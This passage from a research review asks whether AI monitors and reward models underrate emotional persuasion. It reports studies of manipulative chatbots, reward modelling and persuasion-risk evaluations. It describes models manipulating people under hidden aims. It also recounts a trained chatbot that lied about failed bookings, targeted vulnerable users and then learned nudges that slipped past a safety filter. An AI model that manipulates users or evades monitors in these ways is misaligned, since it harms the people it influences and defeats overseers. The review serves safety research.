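The test puts the detectors at a disadvantage, though. Shen and colleagues point out that they were built to find manipulation, which is useful in itself, and not to predict its effects. The test also measures the size of a belief change but not its direction, so someone who saw through the assistant and moved 20 points away from its aim counts the same as someone who moved 20 points towards it. Balanced advice can also change a belief without any manipulation for a detector to find. A fairer test would use only the conversations where the assistant had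 a hidden aim and measure movement towards that aim.

### Predicting the change directly

Shen and colleagues also asked four models to predict each person's second rating from the conversation, the statement and the person's first rating. In the table, a negative average error means the predicted ratings were too low overall. The average miss is the average size of the errors, whether the predictions were too high or too low.

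| Model | Correlation with actual change (r) | Average error (points) | Average miss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | −1.3 | 14.3 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.44 | +2.8 | 16.6 |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | 0.41 | +2.1 | 15.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.38 | −0.1 | 15.6 |

The models could partly predict whose beliefs would change more, but were poor at estimating by how much. Beliefs changed by 15.7 points on average, so predicting no change for everyone would have given an average error of 15.7 points. Only GPT-4o had a clearly smaller error, and Gemini and Llama did slightly worse than that baseline.

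Even the correlations probably overstate how well the models could forecast the effect of a message. Like Han and colleagues' judge, the models read the person's side of the conversation, which may have revealed the result. They also had the person's first rating, which alone gives some information about the likely change, because someone who starts at 95 can rise by only 5 points but can fall by 95. The study has no baseline that uses only that rating.

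For the same reason, the models' correlations of about 0.4 aren't directly comparable with the detectors' scores. The detectors didn't have the first rating, and the researchers compared those scores with only the size of the change, not its direction.

Shen and colleagues say GPT-4o predicted too little change and Gemini and Llama predicted too much. DeepSeek's average error was close to zero. These results count against the idea that models generally underestimate persuasion, the way all eight models did under the observer prompt on ChangeMyView. But the average errors are small, and a model that underestimated rises and falls equally would have an average error of zero.

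Adding details about the person, such as age, education and personality scores, made little difference. DeepSeek's correlation rose from 0.38 to 0.42, but GPT-4o's fell slightly. The conversation may already have contained most of the useful information.

All four models had their lowest correlations, between 0.18 and 0.34, when the assistant used a profile and had a benign aim. GPT-4o had its highest, 0.54, when the assistant used a profile and had a harmful aim. Shen and colleagues suggest that change is easier to predict when the persuasion is more obvious. If so, a monitor would be least useful against subtle influence. The evidence for this is limited, because for three of the four models the size of the errors didn't differ significantly between versions of the assistant.

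None of these results separates emotional tactics from others, so they can't show whether overseers discount emotional appeals. A model with no average error might underestimate the effect of guilt and overestimate the effect of an expert's endorsement by the same amount. The dataset is public, and the assistant named the tactic it used in each reply, so comparing prediction errors across tactics would be an easy next step. Researchers would need to treat the labels with caution, because two trained people who labelled the tactics in 98 replies agreed on only 55% of them.

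### More manipulation, similar results

In the Google DeepMind experiments, Akbulut and colleagues compared how often a model manipulates people (its "propensity") with how much people's beliefs or actions change (its "efficacy"). The nine experiments involved 10,101 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India, and covered public policy, finance and health.

In the policy experiments, people said how far they supported a proposal, such as letting the police use live facial recognition in public. Some then discussed it with Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden aim of arguing for one side. Others read six cards that argued for one side. Afterwards, everyone gave their view again and could sign a petition or donate part of their bonus to a campaign group. They didn't learn until the end that the group was fictitious.

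The researchers gave the model one of two sets of instructions. Under explicit steering, they told it to use manipulative cues. Under non-explicit steering, they gave it the same kind of aim without mentioning the cues, and told it not to deceive people or invent misinformation.

The LLM judge counted cues only in the policy conversations because the researchers hadn't checked its accuracy on other subjects. The percentages for people in the table below come from the published counts. "Changed sides" covers people who began on the opposite side from the argument they received. "Became much firmer" covers those who began neutral or on the same side and moved at least halfway to the end of the scale.

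| Policy experiments | Explicit steering | Non-explicit steering | Cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model replies with a manipulative cue | 30.3% | 8.8% | |
| People who changed sides | 49% | 46% | 31% |
| People who became much firmer | 56% | 55% | 47% |
| People who signed the petition | 40% | 39% | 34% |
| People who donated | 15% | 15% | 12% |

Explicit steering more than tripled the rate of manipulative cues but made no significant difference to any of the four outcomes. It could still have had a modest effect. The data are consistent with anything from about 3 percentage points fewer people changing sides to about 9 points more.

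The manipulative instructions helped more clearly in the other subjects. Across all three subjects and four outcomes, explicit steering did significantly better than non-explicit steering in three of the 12 comparisons and never significantly worse. The largest difference was in health, where people chose between two invented supplements. There, 55% switched to the other supplement under explicit steering, compared with 41% under non-explicit steering.

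Manipulation may not explain that difference. In the health experiments, people also rated the explicitly steered model as more knowledgeable and more helpful. A dull, repetitive assistant could persuade fewer people whatever tactics it used, and no one counted the manipulative cues in these conversations. The experiments therefore support only the conclusion that the rate of such cues does not reliably predict how many people a model will persuade.

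### Why fear and guilt seemed to backfire

Akbulut and colleagues also compared policy conversations that contained a particular cue with those that didn't. People were less likely to change their beliefs in the intended direction when the model had appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely when it had attacked an outside group or cast doubt on sources such as the news media.

This may not mean that an overseer should expect fear and guilt to fail, because the researchers randomly assigned the instructions but not the cues. The model chose when to use a cue and could base that choice on how the conversation was going. If it used guilt mainly when people resisted, guilt would appear most often in conversations that were already failing.

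An invented example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose a guilt appeal makes everyone 10 percentage points more likely to change their mind. The model talks with 100 receptive people and 100 resistant ones, and uses guilt on 20 of the receptive people and 80 of the resistant ones.

| People who changed their mind | Receptive | Resistant | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a guilt appeal | 14 of 20 (70%) | 24 of 80 (30%) | 38 of 100 (38%) |
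| Without a guilt appeal | 48 of 80 (60%) | 4 of 20 (20%) | 52 of 100 (52%) |

Guilt helps in both groups, yet the overall figures make it look as if guilt lowers the success rate by 14 points.

The topic could produce a misleading correlation in the same way. Danger is more relevant to an argument for facial recognition than to one for a railway, and people may hold firmer views about policing than about trains. Some of the correlations could also be due to chance, since the researchers tested several cues against four outcomes and describe no correction for multiple comparisons. The judge's mistakes on borderline cases also affect which conversations count as containing an appeal to fear.

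Researchers can avoid the main problem by randomizing when the model uses an emotional appeal. PUPPET comes close, because it randomized which emotional tactic the assistant could use in each reply. Researchers could compare people whose assistants could use guilt early in the conversation with people whose assistants could use a different emotional tactic at that point, whether or not the assistants used those tactics. In the fear experiments that Tannenbaum and colleagues pooled, experimenters chose who saw the frightening message, and fear appeals were persuasive on average.

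A smaller study also chose the appeals in advance. In *When LLMs Manipulate*, Asif, Rosales Laguan and colleagues (2026) gave 120 people 12 tasks each, with either neutral or manipulative advice from a language model. The manipulative advice cited experts or officials, created emotional urgency, claimed that most people agreed, or appealed to the good of others. The researchers varied the order of the conditions from person to person and scored the responses on a vulnerability index from 0 to 1.

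| Type of advice | Average vulnerability index |
|---|---|
| Authority | 0.58 |
| Emotional urgency | 0.53 |
| Claims that most people agree | 0.49 |
| Appeals to the good of others | 0.46 |
| Neutral | 0.22 |

Appeals to authority had the highest average score, but emotional urgency was close behind and far above neutral advice. This fits poorly with the idea that emotional pressure backfires. The strength of the wording mattered more than the type of appeal. The mildest emotional advice scored 0.37 and the strongest scored 0.69, above the average for authority.

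However, the index is an awkward measure of persuasion because it combines whether people followed the advice with changes in their trust and how emotionally they reacted. An emotional message could raise the index by upsetting people without changing their decision. "Emotional urgency" covers scarcity and time pressure as well as fear. Asif and colleagues report no test of whether authority and emotional urgency differed from each other, and they recruited people through academic mailing lists and professional online communities. The study is weak evidence that authority works better than emotion, though it suggests that both can influence people.

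### Two kinds of mistake

An overseer that confuses manipulative language with influence can let through emotional messages that persuade people. It can also flag emotional language while letting through plain messages that mislead people.

The first mistake can happen even if the overseer labels every tactic correctly. Suppose a monitor holds back any reply that it predicts will shift people's beliefs by at least 7 points on a 100-point scale. A guilt trip would shift them by 12 points, and a misleading statistic by 8. If the monitor predicts the statistic's effect correctly but halves the guilt trip's, it will hold back the statistic and let the guilt trip through, with a predicted shift of only 6 points. An emotional discount could cause the same kind of miss wherever an overseer uses predicted effects to decide which messages need attention.

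The second mistake is easy to make because people often explain manipulation by contrasting emotion with facts. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) introduces Google DeepMind's research with two imagined models. One gives someone facts that help them make a good health decision, and the other uses fear to pressure them into a bad one. An overseer also has to handle the reverse cases, such as a frightening but true warning or, as in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, a persuasive list of factual claims that is partly false.

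Akbulut and colleagues' eight cues would miss many calm falsehoods. The list includes false promises, but not invented statistics or selective use of true facts. Under non-explicit steering, the model had a hidden aim throughout, but more than nine in ten of its replies on policy contained none of the cues, so a monitor that looked only for them would have passed those replies. Even so, 46% of the people who started on the other side changed their minds.

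Openly emotional wording can also distract an overseer from a more effective tactic. A monitor looking for neediness or guilt would probably catch a companion chatbot's plea that it needs the user, but it might well miss a hint that there is one more thing to say. In De Freitas and colleagues' experiment, that kind of hint kept people chatting much longer.

How much each mistake matters depends on what the overseer is for. Akbulut and colleagues regard manipulation as harmful in itself, whether or not it succeeds, because it undermines people's ability to reason. A company that shares this view could ban guilt trips, and its monitor would only need to recognise them. If the company also wants to know which replies are changing customers' decisions, it needs a separate estimate of their effect, which it can check by measuring what customers do. It would also have to check the facts in calm,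 factual-sounding replies, because neither the ban nor the estimate tests whether they are true.

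## What happens when AI feedback that discounts emotion trains a reward model?

When developers use an overseer's judgments as training data, its mistakes can change how another model writes. If the overseer discounts emotion, using its preferences as the reward tends to make that model's writing drier. But when the overseer's job is to limit emotional influence, the same discount lets more of it through.

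### How preferences become a reward

An AI labeller's choice between two condolence notes is one of many thousands of choices to which developers fit a reward model. The reward model gives each reply a score, r. The standard formula linking scores to choices, which Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, also use, is the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

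The function σ turns a difference in scores into a probability. If the two replies have equal scores, the labeller should pick A half the time. If A scores one point higher, the labeller should pick it 73% of the time, and if A scores three points higher, 95% of the time.

Fitting the reward model means finding scores that make the labeller's choices as probable as possible. Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, write this as minimising a total to which each pair of replies adds −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)). A pair ranked correctly by one point adds 0.31 and a pair ranked wrongly by one point adds 1.31, so wrongly ranked pairs change the scores most.

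Finally, the developers train the chatbot, which researchers call the policy, to write replies that score higher.

The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so a labeller that marked every reply down by the same amount would make the same choices, and its harshness would not affect training. A discount on emotion does affect training because it lowers some replies' scores more than others'.

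### When the overseer supplies the reward

In an invented example, the reward depends on the strength of a reply's argument, s, and on its emotional force, e:

r = s + w·e

The weight w is how much a unit of emotion counts compared with a unit of argument. It is 1 for the audience and 0.4 for the AI labeller.

| | Argument (s) | Emotion (e) | Audience's reward (w = 1) | AI labeller's reward (w = 0.4) |
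|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply A | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1.8 |
| Reply B | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Chance of preferring A | | | 73% | 45% |

The labeller gives reply A some credit for its emotion, but too little to make up for its weaker argument.

Training can turn a nearly even preference of 45% against 55% into a firm rule. In *From Constitutions to Control*, for example, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) collected several candidate replies to each prompt and trained the policy only on the one with the highest reward. That method would choose B every time with the labeller's reward and A every time with the audience's.

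Training favours the drier reply, B, here because A's emotion comes at the expense of its argument. A has one less unit of argument than B and two more of emotion, so it earns a higher reward only if w is above 0.5. A reply with s = 2 and e = 2 would score higher than both under either reward, since even the labeller gives emotion a positive weight. A policy trained on this labeller's choices would therefore still add emotion where doing so didn't weaken the argument, and would stop only if w fell to zero or below.

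The ChangeMyView results allow a rough guess at the size of the effect. On average, the models judged 24% of purely emotional replies persuasive, compared with 50% of purely logical ones. If they compared pairs of replies on the same scale they used for single replies, the preference formula implies that they would pick the emotional reply over the logical one about 24% of the time. By the same formula, the people who wrote the posts would pick the emotional reply between 43% and 51% of the time. Both estimates are very uncertain because they rest on only about 60 emotional replies.

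The models showed little sign of discounting replies that combined emotion with other appeals. A reward model trained on their choices might therefore learn mainly to penalize emotion without reasons, and not emotional arguments. That could still affect writing such as condolence notes, which are meant to comfort someone and contain little argument. Such feedback might also help explain why some models tone down emotion when they continue other people's posts, though no one has traced this to AI labels.

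### When the overseer supplies the restraint

Suppose that developers train a chatbot on its users' ratings, and users like emotional replies. The developers worry about manipulation, so they add an overseer that estimates how much each reply's emotion will influence people and subtracts a penalty. Each unit of emotion adds 1 point from users' ratings, and the overseer subtracts 1.5 points for the influence it detects.

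| Effect of one more unit of emotion | Overseer detects all of its influence | Overseer detects 40% of its influence |
|---|---|---|
| Reward from users | +1.0 | +1.0 |
| Penalty from the overseer | −1.5 | −0.6 |
| Total | −0.5 | +0.4 |

If the overseer detects all of the influence, adding emotion lowers the total, so training makes the chatbot less emotional. If it detects only 40%, adding emotion raises the total, so training makes the chatbot more emotional despite the penalty. The same happens whenever the overseer detects less than two-thirds of the influence.

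The developers could raise the penalty, but if the overseer detects 40% of the influence, they would have to set it above 2.5 points per unit. That would be too harsh on any emotion whose effect the overseer estimates correctly. If the overseer underestimated the effect of guilt but not of excitement, for instance, the higher penalty could remove harmless enthusiasm along with the guilt trips.

Penalising guilt trips on sight would avoid this problem, but the policy could still learn tactics that the overseer doesn't recognise.

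*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) gave an early demonstration of that risk. The researchers trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, on ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users told a chatbot therapist that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and gave high ratings to replies that encouraged it. The chatbot learned to give such replies. When only 2% of users rewarded them, it learned to identify those users from their descriptions and behaved normally with everyone else.

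Williams and colleagues then used GPT-4o-mini as a filter to remove harmful conversations from the training data. They tried four versions, and none was best in every setting. In the therapy setting, the filter removed many of the harmful conversations, but the policy still learned to behave harmfully from the borderline cases that got through.

The filter backfired in a setting where the chatbot tried to book a trip and the booking tool failed. Users rated the chatbot poorly when it admitted the error, so without the filter it learned to say that the booking had succeeded. The filter detected this lie, so with the filter the chatbot stopped lying and learned to talk people out of the trip, which the filter did not detect. For example, it asked whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

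This is the same mechanism as in the invented example, but the experiment didn't measure emotion. The users were also models, and the filter was a small model from 2024. A stronger model might have detected the nudge.

A similar problem occurred in a real product in 2025, when OpenAI withdrew a version of ChatGPT that flattered users and agreed with them too much. The company later said that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had probably weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Researchers are still studying the side effects of such ratings, including political ones in *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (2026).

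### Do AI labels undervalue emotion?

No published study seems to have measured how much weight a reward model trained on AI feedback gives to emotion. *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (October 2026) listed a related experiment, training with rewards that score both empathy and correctness, as future work. But several studies have compared the labels that people and models give to the same replies.

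The most relevant comparison is evidence against a discount. In *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis*, Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith (2026) had GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash choose between the replies in 27,734 pairs that people had already judged. The researchers used an automated method to identify ways the replies differed, then estimated how each difference affected the choices. One difference was whether a reply talked about personal growth, challenge and resilience or about emotions, empathy and spirituality. People and models both tended to prefer the emotional replies, but the models' preference was at least seven percentage points stronger.

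That could partly reflect a dislike of talk about personal growth, since the comparison measures one against the other. The replies also came from ordinary chatbot conversations, where emotional language is often meant to comfort the user. A labeller might welcome empathy there and still undervalue an emotional appeal in a fundraising letter.

In *Feedback Forensics*, Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) compared which reply people and GPT-4-Turbo preferred in each of about 10,000 pairs. Another model identified which reply in each pair showed more of each of 40 traits, including emotion. The researchers measured how strongly each trait was associated with being preferred, on a scale from −1 to 1. People and GPT-4-Turbo had similar preferences, though GPT-4-Turbo's were generally stronger.

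Emotion wasn't among the five traits with the largest differences between labellers, so GPT-4-Turbo and any group of people differed on it by at most about 0.06. This is limited evidence against a discount, because the measure gives a trait a low score if the two replies rarely differ in it. The difference could still be large in the few pairs where emotion mattered.

A reward model might also learn to score less emotional writing higher because it has learned to favour formal writing. GPT-4-Turbo's preference for formal language was 0.17, compared with 0.10 to 0.13 for people. Wedgwood and colleagues found that, in academic advice from Reddit, GPT-5.1 favoured longer and more formal comments than people did. If formal writing is usually less emotional, training a policy on such labels could make its writing less emotional even if the labeller did not penalise emotion itself.

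*Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (2025) comes closest to finding that LLM judges discount emotion. It reports that people reward creative and engaging replies more than LLM judges do. Emotion can make a reply more engaging, but so can a joke or a good example. The comparison may also have been unfair because the LLM judges weren't told to value creativity.

Human labellers also disagree about how much to reward emotion. Arena, which ranks chatbots by people's votes, analysed the tone of competing replies in 2025. Very positive replies beat neutral ones 64% of the time, which corresponds to a reward difference of about 0.58 under the preference formula. Neutral replies lost to every other tone except mildly negative. Very negative replies beat neutral ones 54% of the time, perhaps because some users ask chatbots to insult them for fun.

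These win rates don't show that tone caused the votes, since models that write enthusiastically may also give better answers. Oprea and Bâra found a much weaker pattern in another widely used dataset, in which people chose the more helpful or less harmful of two replies. The chosen replies expressed slightly more joy and love and the rejected ones slightly more anger, but the correlation between positive sentiment and being chosen was only about 0.017.

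Part of the disagreement may come from what the researchers measured. A moving account of a child's illness and an insult both score low on positive sentiment, so that score can't show whether emotional force helps a reply. The two groups of people may also have wanted different things from a chatbot. To find out whether AI labels discount emotion, researchers therefore need people and models to judge the same replies for the same purpose.

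### How a bias in the labels reaches the trained model

Even a mild preference in the training labels can become a strong one in the reward model. Bharadwaj and colleagues studied five features of chatbot replies: length, list formatting, jargon, vagueness and sycophancy. For each feature, they used a model to create 100 pairs of replies that differed mainly in that feature, and three people judged each pair. The preference models' choices differed from the human majority's 39.4% of the time.

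Part of that disagreement is probably noise, since three different people could easily have produced a different majority. But the disagreements also had a pattern. On average, the presence of these features correlated at −0.12 with people's choices in the test pairs and at +0.36 with a reward model's choices.

The researchers looked for the cause in the reward models' training data. When only one of two replies contained jargon, the labels favoured that reply just 54.4% of the time. Yet the reward models disagreed with people in more than half of the test pairs about jargon, usually because the models scored the reply with jargon higher. Reward models might also amplify a small emotional discount in AI labels, although emotion wasn't one of the five features.

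The results for sycophancy are another reason not to expect AI feedback to discount all emotional language. Three LLM evaluators, including GPT-4o, preferred the more sycophantic reply about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. The sycophantic replies often praised the user's insight and gushed about the topic. The evaluators evidently didn't mark down this emotional language, at least when it flattered the user.

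Gaebler and colleagues followed a bias through the whole process, from AI labels to the trained policy. They turned Anthropic's published constitution for its Claude models, which describes how the models should behave, into a rubric of 329 separately scored criteria. Three open models each scored candidate replies on the 89 criteria most useful for the experiments, and ranked the replies by how well they followed the constitution. The researchers then found the weight for each criterion that best explained the rankings. The formula r = s + w·e is a version of this weighted reward with two criteria instead of 89.

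The constitution discourages sycophancy, but the reward fitted to rankings from Google's Gemma 3 12B gave it a positive weight. The weight was near zero for Qwen3 14B and negative for GPT-OSS 20B. So a labeller's choices can reward something its instructions discourage, and labellers with the same instructions can differ in whether they reward it. Similarly, a labeller told not to discount emotional appeals might still do so.

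Because the weight was visible, the researchers could change it. When they penalised sycophancy more heavily, the trained policies' ratings of a text depended less on whether the user had claimed to like it. The improvement extended to arguments, although the policies had been trained only on poems and mathematical solutions.

In another experiment, the researchers altered some labels to favour job recommendations that fitted gender stereotypes. Policies trained with ordinary reward models, which learn from the text without a rubric, then made more stereotyped recommendations for both jobs and films, although the altered labels had nothing to do with films. Policies trained with the rubric-based reward hardly changed their recommendations. The rubric had a criterion for whether a reply treated people differently by sex but none for which sex it favoured, so the reward model had little means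 of learning the stereotype.

A rubric might not block an emotional discount in the same way. If it included a criterion for emotional force, the reward model could directly learn the low weight the labeller gives that criterion. Developers could at least see that weight and raise it, whereas the discount would be much harder to notice in an ordinary reward model.

The same method could measure the discount. People, rather than a model, would score a set of persuasive replies for argument strength and emotional force, because a model that underrates emotion might also get those scores wrong. Other people and an AI labeller would then choose between the replies, and researchers would fit a separate reward to each set of choices.

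The comparison would use the weight on emotion divided by the weight on argument, which is w in the worked example. The weight on emotion alone could be misleading, because a labeller that makes very consistent choices, as GPT-4-Turbo seems to, can have larger weights than people on everything. It could therefore give emotion a larger weight than people do and still discount it relative to argument.

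## Can models stand in for real audiences when persuasion risk is measured?

Before releasing a model, developers may want to know how well it can persuade people. The most direct test is to let it talk to people and measure how much their beliefs or actions change. Such experiments are slow and expensive, and some, such as trying to defraud people or discourage them from voting, would be unethical, so developers often use models in place of people.

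In some tests, a model plays the listener, and the score depends on what the listener says or does. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie, 2026) describes two such games that OpenAI published in 2024. In MakeMePay, the model being tested plays a con artist and tries to get money from a second model. In MakeMeSay, it tries to get the second model to say a secret codeword without noticing. In other tests, an LLM judge rates how persuasive a text is.

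Both methods could give misleading results if models respond to emotional appeals differently from people. A simulated listener that discounted such appeals would make an emotionally manipulative model look less dangerous than it is.

### What developers and regulators do

Anthropic tests whether its models can run influence campaigns on social media. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, describes two levels of risk. At Tier 1, a model can automate more than half of the infrastructure steps of a campaign that would normally take several sophisticated actors. At Tier 2, it can run a deceptive campaign from start to finish with less than 10% human oversight. It can also build relationships, exploit people's trust and change their beliefs over a long period without their knowledge.

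The test takes place in a simulated social media environment with obstacles such as account bans. The model tries to lower turnout for a candidate in one scenario and to inflame divisions between groups with emotionally charged messages in the other. Anthropic used a version of the model that had less training to refuse harmful requests, because the fully trained version refused both tasks. The less restricted version's median scores were 29.5 and 28.5 out of 32, compared with 24.0 and 23.5 for the earlier Mythos 5.

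Those scores fall in the range Anthropic associates with Tier 2, but the company called the result inconclusive. The model scored so close to the maximum that the test no longer distinguishes well between levels of ability. Claude also played the social media users, so the test can't show whether real people would trust the model or keep their new beliefs. The test could underestimate the effect of divisive messages if these simulated users are harder to anger than people are, or overestimate it if they are easier to anger. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that the system card for Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, also has a section on influence campaigns.

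Google DeepMind includes people in its tests. It added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) quotes the definition, which covers models that someone could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes situations. The April 2026 version still includes this risk, according to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. King writes that the company bases its manipulation tests of models such as Gemini 3 Pro on its nine experiments with people. A model's success in one domain, such as finance, didn't predict its success in another.

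OpenAI gave persuasion a lower priority in its safety framework in April 2025. One researcher quoted by Fortune (2025) called the decision a mistake, given how persuasive models were becoming. Another thought it reasonable to deal with malicious persuasion through the terms of service, and said the risk is hard to evaluate before release. The risk ratings at the start of OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, but not persuasion.

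The European Union's Code of Practice, a voluntary way for companies to meet some of their obligations under the EU's AI Act, requires more of developers on this point. Its safety chapter applies to the most advanced general-purpose models. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, providers must always assess four risks, including harmful manipulation. They must estimate how likely and how severe the harm is, decide whether the risk is acceptable, and reduce it if it isn't. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) adds that they must develop scenarios of how the harm could happen, and lists model evaluations among the ways to analyse it.

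Companies that sign the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) acknowledge that they will often need methods at least as good as the state of the art. It isn't obvious which methods are state of the art for persuasion.

### Nine tests of the same fifteen models

If automated tests all measured a general ability to persuade, they should rank models in a similar order. Dementaviciute and colleagues checked this in October 2026 by running nine published tests on the same 15 models. They used GPT-4.1-mini for every simulated listener and GPT-4o for every judge, so that these choices wouldn't cause differences between tests.

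The table shows the eight tests that gave stable results. The last column is the rank correlation between a model's persuasion score and its general capability, which the researchers measured with tests of knowledge, reasoning and following instructions.

| Test | What the model had to do | What determined its score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subjective Opinion | Argue for a social or political claim | Change in the listener's stated support | 0.90 |
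| Rationale | Justify choosing one debate argument over another | A judge's comparison with a text by GPT-4 | 0.65 |
| Reduce Meat | Persuade a simulated person to eat less meat | Change in the listener's stated intentions | 0.63 |
| Rewrite Text | Make a text by a person more persuasive | A scoring model trained on people's judgements | 0.58 |
| MakeMeSay | Get the listener to say a codeword unknowingly | Share of games won | 0.58 |
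| Benign Request | Talk a reluctant listener into something harmless | A judge's rating | 0.50 |
| MakeMePay | Con the listener out of money | Dollars donated | −0.04 |
| False Claim | Write misleading evidence for a false answer | Share of the listener's answers containing the falsehood | −0.57 |

The average rank correlation between pairs of these tests was only 0.25, with an uncertainty range of 0.00 to 0.50. Seven models came first in at least one of the nine tests. Claude Fable 5.1 came first in two tests and last in another.

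Random variation in the scores probably isn't the main cause of the low average correlation. When the researchers split each test's items in half at random, the two halves ranked the models similarly. Correcting for the remaining noise raised the correlation only to 0.29.

The tests' results agreed least for the most capable models. The researchers ran ten models on their own computers and used the other five, including Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol, through the developers' online interfaces (APIs). The average correlation between tests was 0.35 among the ten local models and 0.00 among the five API models. Five models is a small sample, and some disagreement is likely when models have similar ability. But safety frameworks and regulation mainly concern models like these five, and the choice of test could largely decide which of them looks most dangerous.

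### Why the tests disagree

Part of the disagreement between tests comes from models that refuse some tasks but not others. Dementaviciute and colleagues scored refusals as zero, so a model that refuses to play a con artist gets the same score as one that tries and fails. Claude Fable 5.1 refused every game of MakeMeSay and nearly every game of MakeMePay. Leaving out refusals and empty answers raised the average correlation between tests from 0.25 to 0.34.

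That correction misses indirect refusals. In the False Claim test, GPT-5.6 Sol rarely refused outright, but 64% of its paragraphs corrected the false claim instead of supporting it. When it did support the claim, it convinced the listener 91% of the time, compared with 63% for the median model. It may have supported mainly the claims that were easiest to defend, so 91% could overstate its ability. Still, its low score on the full test shows that it was unwilling to deceive and gives little evidence of how well it could.

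Anthropic largely avoided this problem in its influence campaign test by using a less restricted model. A developer can measure what a model can do before safety training, then separately measure how often the released version agrees to do it. Outside researchers can usually test only the released version, so they need to report refusals separately from successful persuasion.

General capability also affects the rankings. A more capable model may write clearer arguments and stay on topic, which could raise its persuasion score. Two tests can then agree because both measure general capability. When the researchers controlled for capability, the average correlation between tests fell from 0.25 to 0.15.

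Controlling for model capability weakened the correlation between one pair of tests and revealed a positive correlation between another. The correlation between Subjective Opinion and Reduce Meat fell from 0.56 to about zero, while the correlation between False Claim and Reduce Meat rose from −0.11 to 0.39. More capable models refused to support false claims more often, which had hidden some of the similarity between False Claim and Reduce Meat.

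The type of task may also matter. The five tests of mostly rational persuasion had an average correlation of 0.56 with one another, while the three manipulation tests (MakeMePay, MakeMeSay and False Claim) averaged 0.03. This difference was no longer statistically significant once the researchers allowed for the 18 ways they had grouped the tests. It also shrank by about two-thirds after they accounted for either refusals or capability.

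None of this measures how accurately the tests predict human reactions. Two tests can each be accurate for their own task and still disagree because they measure different skills. They can also agree and both be wrong, especially if they use the same simulated listener. Replacing GPT-4.1-mini with a Claude model in two of the tests produced similar rankings, with correlations of 0.77 and 0.83, but the two models might make the same errors.

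The study's only direct check against people was for the Rationale test, where GPT-4o agreed with 77% of 211 human verdicts (kappa = 0.62). Those verdicts were about which text was more persuasive, not whether anyone had changed their mind.

The study also doesn't compare emotional messages with matched unemotional ones. Benign Request offers the model 15 manipulative strategies, and False Claim uses 11, including appeals to authority and conformity. If the simulated listener discounted emotional appeals, this could have affected the rankings without anyone noticing.

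### Predicting real experiments

Developers have known for some time that model scores can differ from people's reactions. *Measuring the Persuasiveness of Language Models* (Anthropic, 2024) reports an experiment with 3,832 people and models from the first three generations of Claude. Participants rated their support for a claim from 1 to 7, read an argument of about 250 words, and rated their support again. Anthropic also had models score the arguments, but the models' scores "did not correlate well" with the human results.

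Anthropic suggested that models might prefer their own arguments, agree too readily with what they read, or lack the social understanding the task requires. None of these explanations involves emotion. Rhetorical and emotional language also persuaded people in the experiment less than logic and evidence did, even when the evidence was invented. So a model that gave the emotional arguments lower scores would have been right about their average effect, though it could still have scored them too low.

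Anthropic published the arguments along with the human results. Researchers could have current models predict how far each argument moved people, then compare the models' errors across different kinds of argument. This first test would take little work, but it would be imperfect because the prompt meant to produce emotional arguments asked for a mix of pathos, logos and ethos, and current models may have seen the data in training.

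A later forecasting test had much better results. In 2024, the social scientists Luke Hewitt, Ashwini Ashokkumar and colleagues had GPT-4 simulate how Americans would respond in 70 survey experiments. Its predictions correlated at 0.85 with the 476 effects the experiments had measured. The correlation was 0.90 for unpublished studies, which GPT-4 couldn't have seen in training.

These results don't necessarily conflict with the models' poor performance on ChangeMyView, where they had to predict one stranger's reaction. A survey experiment averages many people's reactions, which removes much of the individual variation. The 70 experiments also covered different subjects and kinds of intervention, and telling large effects from small ones across them may be easier than choosing between two messages on the same issue.

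The correlation also covers all the experiments together, so it can't show whether GPT-4 discounted emotional appeals.

### How to calibrate a monitor

A monitor's developers can correct for a discount if they know how large it is. To measure it, they would collect messages like those the monitor will see in use and have people label the appeals in each. Where possible, they would write several versions of a message with the same reasons, such as one that is plain, one that adds fear and one that adds guilt.

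They would then randomly assign people to read one of the messages and measure their views before and after, along with their behavior if that matters for the product. A control group that reads something unrelated would show how many people change their answers anyway. The monitor would predict the same outcome from the message alone.

The developers would next calculate the emotional discount, D, for each type of appeal. The figures below are invented, with evidence as the comparison.

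| Type of message | Persuaded people | Monitor's prediction | D | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | 45% | 40% | | +5 points |
| Fear | 42% | 27% | 10 points | +15 points |
| Guilt | 30% | 35% | −10 points | −5 points |

The monitor's predictions are 5 points too low for evidence, which could be due to general caution. The correction for an emotional message has to include this error as well as the discount:

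correction = (h_C − m_C) + D

For fear, that is 5 + 10 = 15 points. For guilt, it is 5 − 10 = −5 points, because the monitor overestimates how well guilt works. If the developers grouped equal numbers of fear and guilt appeals into one emotional category, the discount would be zero, and they would miss both errors.

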